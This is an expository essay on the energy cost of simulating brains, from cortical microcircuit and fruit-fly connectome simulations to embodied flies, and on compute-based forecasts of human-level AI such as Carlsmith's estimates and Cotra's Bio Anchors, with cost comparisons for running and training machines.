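The standard test for this kind of computing is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the circuit beneath one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compiles the results up to 2023. It reports the energy per synaptic event, which is the energy used during the simulation divided by the number of times a spike reached a synapse. In ten simulated seconds, the network produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

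The last column of the table compares each result with the 0.03 to 0.3 pJ that a synaptic operation uses in the human brain. SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small, low-power processors. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure, and an IPU is a Graphcore accelerator in which each core has its own fast memory.

| Year | Hardware | Speed | Energy per synaptic event | Multiple of the brain's |
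| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Supercomputer, 12 nodes | 2.5 times slower than real time | 9,900 nJ | 33–330 million |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 times slower | 4,400 nJ | 15–150 million |
| 2018 | Tesla V100 GPU | 1.8 times slower | 470 nJ | 1.6–16 million |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | real time | 600 nJ | 2–20 million |
| 2022 | One node with two CPUs | 1.5 times faster | 330 nJ | 1.1–11 million |
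| 2023 | RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 times faster | 74 nJ | 250,000–2.5 million |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 times faster | 48 nJ | 160,000–1.6 million |
| 2026 | Four IPUs | 22.7 times faster | 13 nJ | 44,000–440,000 |

The energy per event fell about 750-fold in eight years, but this overstates the improvement because the IPU figure covers only the four accelerators, while Senk and colleagues' definition covers everything that draws power from the wall socket. More efficient hardware is also not always faster. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that a Jetson TX2 used 300 nJ per event, less than the V100, but ran 25 times slower than real time.

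Senk and colleagues put the remaining gap to biology at five to six orders of magnitude. Their range for a biological synapse, 0.019 to 0.76 pJ, is wider than the one used here. By their range, 12 nJ per event is 16,000 to 630,000 times the biological figure, so the gap could be nearer four orders of magnitude.

We can check this without counting synaptic operations. The four IPUs use about 12.6 J for each simulated second. The real tissue has a volume of roughly 2 cubic millimetres, so it would use about 30 µJ per second at the human brain's average of 14 mW per gram, or about 70 µJ at the rat cortex's rate of about 33 mW per gram. The simulation therefore uses roughly 200,000 to 450,000 times as much energy as the tissue.

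As in other chips, very little of this energy goes to arithmetic. An ordinary computer has to fetch the weights from a separate memory. A spike in this model has about 3,900 targets, and their entries are scattered through that memory.

The IPUs avoid these fetches by keeping all 300 million synapses on the chips. Even three memory accesses per event, at 100 pJ each, would use only 0.3 nJ of the 13 nJ. Most of the rest probably goes to keeping the chips running while their cores wait for one another. The IPUs draw about 290 W and finish each step in 4.4 microseconds. Each parallel thread processes an average of 2.7 synapses per step, but the busiest thread processes several times as many, and the others must wait for it to finish.

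Researchers would like to run simulations 100 times faster than real time, because learning in a brain can take hours or days. Each simulation step would then have to finish in one microsecond, and sending a message between two computers takes about half of that. Analogue hardware avoids this problem by giving each neuron its own circuit. The analogue machine BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than real time and uses no more than 12 nJ per event. So far it has run only a reduced version of the model, because the machine has only 43 million synapses.

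Simulating these neurons is unnecessary for some purposes. Senk and colleagues point out that a theory of the average activity in the model's eight groups of neurons can reproduce the main statistics of that activity. They still prefer full simulations, partly because learning changes individual synapses.

### The fly's brain on twelve chips

The cortical model has random connections that follow measured averages. Shiu's model of the fruit fly brain uses the fly's real wiring diagram, or connectome, which makes it harder to fit on a chip. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran Shiu's model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. The model has about 140,000 neurons, and the team merged its 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, one for each pair of linked neurons.

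A single Loihi 2 chip has room for up to a million neurons, but the fly's brain filled 12 chips because the space for listing where each spike has to go ran out long before the space for neurons did. Some neurons have more than 10,000 incoming connections, while each core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. The team saved space by letting connections with the same weight share one entry, so that no neuron needed more than 165 entries, but the chips then had to send more spike messages.

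To test the model, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. Loihi 2 simulated each second of activity in 54 ms, about 80 times faster than Brian 2, a widely used simulator for ordinary computers. But only 0.3% of the neurons fired in this test. When every neuron fired five times a second, the chips barely kept up with real time, and at 40 times a second they took 5.8 seconds to simulate one second.

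Wang and colleagues don't report power. The older Loihi chips on the board that the Delft team measured drew about 30 mW each. If the newer chips drew the same, 12 of them would use about 0.36 W, or about 300,000 times the power of a fly's brain. They would run the sugar test faster than real time, which lowers the ratio to about 17,000 when comparing energy per simulated second, but a living brain is much more active than the simulated one in that test.

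The simulation also does less than the brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations, with the same time constants and threshold, and every signal takes 1.8 ms to arrive. The model has no dendrites, no learning, and no hormones or other chemicals that change how neurons respond when a fly is hungry or alert. Its neurons can signal only by spikes, although photoreceptors and many other cells in the fly's visual system signal with continuous voltages. Adding any of these features would increase the energy per simulated second.

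### What detail costs

The largest detailed simulation so far shows how steep that increase can be. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation divides each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion flows. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that the run used 145,728 computing nodes and performed an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 floating-point operations a second. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

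Together, these figures imply about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs fewer than 100,000, not counting its synapses. Fugaku draws about 30 MW at full load, so a simulated second would take nearly a billion joules. A mouse's cortex probably runs on a few milliwatts, so the simulation would use a few hundred billion times as much energy. Nobody knows how much of the detail beyond the integrate-and-fire model matters for what the cortex does.

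Simulations can be far larger if their neurons are simple. *CerebroSim* also describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 GPUs. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the lowest estimate for a person.

### Giving the copy a job

None of the cortical simulations performed a perception or control task. The square millimetre of cortex receives only background input, and the mouse cortex ran in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The fly simulation's sugar test came closer because it traced a taste signal through the brain, but its output did not control an animal or robot.

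*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulates the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single FPGA. It normally takes 87 ms to simulate 100 ms of activity, but runs slower than real time when the whole image is bright. To test recognition, Ye fed 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits into 3,335 visual neurons. A simple classifier, trained on 50,000 examples, then identified the digit from the activity of 554 other neurons and was right 86.9% of the time.

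The same kind of classifier usually scores around 90% when it works directly on the pixels, so the fly's wiring didn't help. Classifying the pixels directly takes 2,560 MACs per digit, while the simulation takes 167 million neuron updates plus the processing of spikes. Ye gives no power figure, but if the board drew 3 W, each digit would take about 0.26 J. The GAP9 chip could do the direct calculation with 0.1 to 0.2 µJ, less than a millionth of that.

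A high score doesn't show that the copy is faithful, either. Ye also tested a version that stored the neurons' states less precisely. It lost 63% of the spikes and its activity hardly resembled the original network's, yet it scored 87.8%, slightly more than the accurate version.

### A fly brain in a simulated body

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulation of the brain was controlling the body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, writes that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

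Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system in which Shiu's brain model and a physics simulation of the body take turns running, 15 ms at a time. The brain model lacks the nerve cord, whose circuits move a real fly's legs. The team instead read out a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and chose by hand how strongly each affects speed or turning. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The model of the visual system was also running, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the simulated fly did.

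The brain model helped determine when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but the trained controllers generated its walking movements. The company says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's behaviour.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic movement is weak evidence that a simulated nervous system works like the real one. They connected a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system to the simulated body of a fly, assigning signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the trained network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, although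 they didn't test one.

A fly connectome may still contribute something. Eon's model used neurons that experiments have linked to turning or feeding, while the worm's connections to the fly's body were arbitrary. But realistic walking isn't evidence for the brain model if a trained controller produces the steps. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes another simulated fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary trained network.

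### What the wiring does by itself

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) tested the wiring more directly by simulating the brain and nerve cord of a female and a male fly, about 160,000 neurons each, and letting the motor neurons' spikes move the simulated body. Where the wiring failed to produce a behaviour, he added an engineered substitute and labelled it as one.

| Behaviour | Result from the wiring |
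| --- | --- |
| Extending the mouthparts to sugar | worked in both flies |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | worked in both, more weakly in the female |
| Rhythmic leg signals | only with smooth firing rates instead of spikes |
| Signalling take-off when an object looms | male only, with an added detector |
| Standing, or walking on six legs | failed in both |
| Staying stable in flight | failed in both |

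The male signalled take-off in all 20 runs with a looming object, but also in 18 of 20 with a harmless rotating drum. Some of the female's failures probably occurred because many cells of the left eye and optic lobe are unidentified in her map.

Muñoz Arias also shuffled the wiring to see how much its exact pattern matters. The feeding response nearly disappeared when he kept the connections but shuffled how many synapses each one had. It survived when he exchanged connections among neurons of the same type, so a machine that only had to reproduce this reflex would not need an exact copy of the map.

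He also rebuilt another team's simulated fly, which had reportedly found its way to an odour only when it used the real wiring. In his version, a hand-written rule steered the fly, and the nervous system supplied only one number, which represented how attractive the odour was.

These simulated flies don't yet allow a comparison of energy per result. Muñoz Arias tracked the energy that passed through the artificial muscles, but not the energy the computer used to run the neurons.

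## What the comparisons imply for the cost of reproducing biological intelligence

If a machine can do one of the brain's jobs, it is tempting to scale up from that job to the whole brain. The usual argument has three premises:

1. A machine can do the job with C operations a second.
2. The job takes up a share s of the brain.
3. A machine could replace the rest of the brain at the same rate of operations for each unit of brain.

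The whole brain's work would then take about C ÷ s operations a second.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that detecting edges and motion as the human retina does takes 1,000 MIPS. He judged the whole brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Engineers can measure C only after deciding what task the hardware must do. Moravec's estimate for the retina is 10^9 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith also considers deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and these suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The retina's share of the brain, s, depends on whether we compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith found that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 1,000 to a million across these measures.

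| Count for the retina | Brain 1,000 times as large | Brain 100,000 times as large | Brain a million times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edges and motion, 10^9 | 10^12 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Firing of output cells, 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The same formula, applied to the same tissue, gives results that differ by a factor of up to 100 million. A 1.4 kg brain weighs about 5,000 times as much as a 0.3 g retina, and scaling by that ratio would reduce Moravec's own result to 5 × 10^12.

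The third premise matters most, because nobody can test it without reproducing the rest of the brain. It may be wrong, because the retina does a specialised job and changes much less with experience than the cortex does.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The chips of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3 million MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but had no independent evidence for that fraction. The chess figure also depends on the software. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, concluded from tests of old and new chess programs that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. *Biological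 Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog post, quotes his comment.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. One of them scales up from a part of the brain.

Carlsmith most trusts the method that adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses perform 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per operation, modeling them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A separate estimate for modeling when neurons fire, at 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, gives the same range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within that range too, partly because many of the processes involved are slow.

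The main reason this range could be too low is that single neurons might be much more complicated than it assumes. If every neuron needed a deep network like the first one that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. A later network imitated the same simulated cell with a thousandth of the parameters, which makes that total less likely.

The third method uses the Landauer limit. A computer that ran on 20 W and used the least possible energy for each erased bit could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits of current chips. This isn't a strict upper limit on what the brain's work requires, because the brain's operations may not erase bits the way a chip's do, but Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more.

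The fourth method estimates the brain's computing speed from how fast it communicates internally. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano estimates that axons carry about 10^9 bytes a second over long distances in the brain and 10^11 over short ones. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, exchanges 10^12 bytes a second with its memory and 3 × 10^11 with other chips. If evolution and chip designers divide resources between communication and computing in similar ways, the brain should compute no faster than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But the research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers, using a different measure of communication, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

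Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are his personal probabilities, and he stresses that experts disagree. He compares the task to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build one. The resulting number may be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

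### Cotra's forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the work of Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, to forecast when someone could afford to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten, she took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, assuming that engineers would use computing less efficiently than evolution had. This gave 10^16 FLOP/s for running the finished machine.

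The computation needed to run the machine is only a small part of Cotra's forecast. At about 10 FLOP/s for each parameter, a network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s would have 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had built by then. Cotra used the trend in earlier networks to estimate the computation needed to train a network of this size. The estimate depends on the horizon, which is the delay before the network gets feedback on how good its actions were. She also considered three other ways of estimating the training computation.

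| Basis | Computation for training | Weight in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 FLOP | 15% |
| What a brain computes while growing up | 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| What all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

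The lifetime figure is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by a billion seconds (about 32 years). For evolution, Cotra assumed 10^20 animals alive at a time, each computing at 10^5 FLOP/s, for 10^16 seconds. The rate per animal is that of a roundworm, since most animals with neurons are about that simple.

Cotra then estimated how fast algorithms would improve, computing prices would fall and companies' spending would grow. From these she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

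### Comparing evolved and engineered devices

The tenfold penalty came partly from a short document that compares natural organs with machines built to do similar work. The document names no author, but a caption from the blog post, reproduced on the wiki page *Paul Christiano*, credits it to Christiano.

| Engineered device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Result for the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
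| Dialysis machine | kidneys | energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | heart | energy use | 10–100 times worse |
| Solar panel | plants | share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | plants | time to repay the energy for making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid fuel | liver | time to repay the energy for making it | 100 times worse |
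| V100 GPU | brain | operations per joule | 10–100 times worse |
| V100 GPU | brain | energy for making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera | eye | performance for the same power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| Moving machines | moving animals | energy use | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as organs for the same performance. His estimates are, as he says, rough. For dialysis, he compared the machine's average of 170 W with 0.5 W for the kidneys, which he guessed from their share of the body's mass. But kidneys are among the most active organs and use about 6 W, so the machine uses only about 30 times as much power. He estimated the energy needed to make something mostly by converting its price into electricity at $0.05 a kilowatt-hour, which counts wages and profits as energy. He gave no calculation for his locomotion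 estimate.

The row for the brain is the most relevant but the least independent, because it relies on the figure that Cotra's penalty was supposed to correct, 10^15 FLOP/s. Christiano assumed that the brain achieves this rate on 20 W, which makes it 300 times as efficient as the V100. He then reduced the gap to between 10 and 100 times, because the V100 calculates more precisely than a brain probably does and moves more data for each operation.

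The gap also changes quickly. By Christiano's figures, a processor from 2000 performed 25 million FLOP per joule, so the brain was two million times as efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that AI hardware in 2026 sustains about 10^12 FLOP per joule in real use, which would reduce the brain's lead to a factor of 50. Such a comparison shows how far engineers had got in a particular year, not a fixed ratio between evolution and engineering. In online discussions of the forecast, critics also doubted that the ratio would be similar across different kinds of device.

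It's also unclear why a gap in energy use should imply a gap in the number of operations. A chip that uses 50 times as much energy per operation doesn't need more operations to recognise a face. Cotra's penalty makes more sense as an allowance for poor software, but the table has no evidence about software.

The other reason for the penalty was a comparison of AI systems with animals. Cotra judged that a program that plays the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee and used about as much computing. Astral Codex Ten asks what the two are supposed to be equally impressive at. Shor more carefully compared bees and neural networks at matching pictures, but the result could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

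### Does the brain's efficiency say anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejects predicting human-level AI by matching the brain's FLOP/s. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 W, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 W, because chips and neurons obviously use energy too differently. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that matching FLOP/s seems more sensible only because we know less about how each uses computation.

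Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, adds that the computing a machine needs depends on how much its builders know. He is confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind as capable as a human one using fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. One reason is that slow neurons limit a brain to about 100 steps in a quick task, while a chip can take millions.

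The amount of computation a task requires can depend heavily on the method. Chance's network for dragonfly steering takes about four million times as many arithmetic steps as a short formula that produces nearly the same flight path, although a real dragonfly may need far fewer steps than the network.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the forecast estimates when people could afford to build AI by training one enormous network, without assuming that they will build it that way. He considered the date a soft upper limit because someone will probably have built AI by then, either with this method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a limit holds only if the expensive method works, and he expected networks like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought a design close to GPT-3's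 was a strong contender.

Karnofsky's argument held up better in this exchange, since larger networks of broadly the same kind kept improving for years. But his defence only partly fits Cotra's forecast. She agreed that her method should give dates that are too late, yet she presented the result as a rough central estimate because she thought other errors made the dates too early.

Yudkowsky supported his view of biology by claiming that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell objects that this treats a synapse as a simple switch, when it does something closer to an analogue multiply-accumulate, which has a minimum energy orders of magnitude higher. If brains are near the practical limit, as he argues, no ordinary machine can perform the brain's operations on much less power than the brain uses.

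His objection is fair, but it applies only to the energy of each operation, while Yudkowsky's main claim is about how many operations a mind needs. A pocket calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers with a tiny fraction of a joule, while a person who takes 20 seconds to do it uses 400 J, however efficient their synapses are.

The measurements in earlier sections also count against using a single ratio. NorthPole labels a picture with less than a hundredth of the visual cortex's energy, while a microcontroller needs about 20,000 times as much power as a fruit fly to detect motion. Applying either ratio to a whole brain would probably give a badly wrong estimate.

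### How the forecast fared

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked Cotra's assumptions against later events. She was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, and right that progress would be fairly smooth and come mainly from more computation.

Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because image recognition is a narrow task that many researchers were working on. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching a 2012 network.

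Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, the computation available for training adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon figure of 10^33 requires 10 billion times more effective compute. This takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth but just under 10 at 10.7-fold, which would mean around 2030. John Crox put the newer growth rates into a related model by Tom Davidson and also got 2030. Cotra's own median was much later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

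The review couldn't test the comparison with the brain, but the forecast depended little on it. With growth this fast, a tenfold error in the training estimate moves the date by only about a year, so a forecast could be accurate even if its figure for the brain were badly wrong.

### The price of a brain's worth of computing

The cost of running a machine for a year is

purchase price ÷ years of use + power × hours × price of electricity

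At Sharma's 10^12 FLOP per joule, a GPU that draws 1,000 W, such as Nvidia's B200, sustains 10^15 FLOP/s. We assume the GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts five years, and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. These are only round numbers, because buyers negotiate very different prices. Cooling and power conversion add 30% to the electricity. The last two rows of the table show what a brain and a body would cost if they ran on electricity.

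| System | Power | Hardware, total | Hardware, per year | Electricity, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.3 kW | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,100 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 130 kW | $5 million | $1 million | $114,000 |
| Human brain | 20 W | – | – | $18 |
| Human body | 100 W | – | – | $88 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the machine draws 65 times as much power as a brain, but its hardware costs nine times as much as its electricity. If engineers matched the brain's efficiency without making the chips cheaper, the yearly cost would fall by only about a tenth. The two costs would be equal if electricity cost about $0.88 a kilowatt-hour, or if the installed GPU cost about $5,700.

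Feeding a person at $5 a day costs about $1,800 a year, which is more than the electricity for the smaller machine.

The GPU's rate is for a chip kept busy with well-organised work. For Qwen 3 32B in batches of 512, measurements by Chung and colleagues work out to about 4 × 10^11 operations per joule, within a factor of three of Sharma's figure. But for a single user, at an estimated 310 pJ per MAC, 10^15 operations a second would need about 155 kW instead of 1 kW.

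Memory could also cost more than arithmetic. Matching the lower estimate of the brain's storage would take 205 accelerators, or roughly $10 million at the same price per accelerator, even if a single accelerator could do all the arithmetic.

Running many copies at once would solve both problems, because they could share one set of stored weights. Cannell assumed this kind of sharing when he estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1 MW, with power and cooling costing about $2,000 a year per agent. However, sharing works only while the copies have the same weights. A brain changes its synapses as it learns, and copies that changed their weights as they learned would each need their own memory.

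Energy matters more at very large scale. One 1.3 kW machine for every living person would need about 10^13 W in total, half of the world's present energy supply. If each machine used 130 kW, they would need about 50 times the world's supply. A company that can't get a larger grid connection for its data centre is also limited by power, however much it can pay for electricity.

### Robots that carry their own power

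For a robot, the price of electricity is almost irrelevant. The electronics of a drone under 50 g can draw at most about 200 mW, and running them for a year would use 18 cents' worth of electricity. The weight of the battery and chips matters more, because the drone has to lift them.

At the GAP9's measured 30 to 80 pJ per MAC, 200 mW supports about 5 to 13 billion operations a second. Shor's central count for a honeybee's brain was 13 billion, so a small drone's power budget may be nearly enough for the same amount of arithmetic, if that count is right. The bee's brain runs on about a ten-thousandth of that power.

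If matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the computer in a larger robot would need 1 kW, ten times what a whole human body uses. The computer alone would need 5 kg of lithium battery for each hour of operation, or 500 kg if matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s. The savings in battery weight would make a more efficient chip worthwhile, even at several times the price.

A robot can send some of this work to a data centre by radio. This suits slow decisions, such as where to go next, but not balance, where even a short delay can make a drone oscillate. The robot also loses the functions handled remotely if the connection fails.

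### Training against growing up

All these figures are for running a machine that already has its abilities. Acquiring those abilities can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

At the prices above, including hardware, the figures for training in Cotra's table would cost:

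| Computation | Electricity | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP (human lifetime) | 0.36 gigawatt-hours | $350,000 |
| 10^30 FLOP (short horizon) | 360,000 gigawatt-hours | $350 billion |
| 10^33 FLOP (medium horizon) | 360 million gigawatt-hours | $350 trillion |

The computation in the second row would take nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2024, which was about 415,000 gigawatt-hours according to Sharma. The computation in the third row would take twice the energy the world uses in a year. But Cotra's figures are for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, the cost in the third row has already fallen to about $480 billion.

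The cost of training is shared among all the copies that are run. If a company spent $350 billion on training and ran a million copies for five years, training would add $70,000 a year to the cost of each copy, over six times the $11,000 a year it costs to run one. With 100 million copies, training would add only $700 a year to each.

The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP seems too low an estimate of the computation needed to reproduce human learning, even though people learn what they know in one lifetime. Training GPT-3 took a tenth of that amount in 2020. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in raw computation that Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest training runs passed the lifetime figure around 2022, but the resulting models still lacked many abilities of a young adult.

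The lifetime figure leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's brain. But counting everything that nervous systems computed during evolution would probably greatly overestimate the computation needed, since engineers don't have to repeat what countless worms computed to stay alive.

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a machine that can do whatever a brain can, including learning new skills. After training, such a machine would still have to learn an unfamiliar job about as well as a person does, without exceeding that rate.

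### Enough hardware without the software

In 1988, Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, but neither it nor the 2008 machine had a program that could do what a person does.

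An estimate like Carlsmith's means that some program would probably work on that much hardware. The brain is evidence that the task is possible, but it doesn't provide a program that a computer can run. Even a complete wiring diagram isn't enough, since the simulated flies that Muñoz Arias built from real wiring couldn't stand or walk on six legs.

Training is the main way to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. Besides computation, it requires suitable data and a way to score the results, which can be harder to get than the hardware. An ordinary graphics card can easily perform a trillion operations a second, Shor's highest count for a honeybee's brain, but nobody has published a program that would let a robot forage as a bee does.
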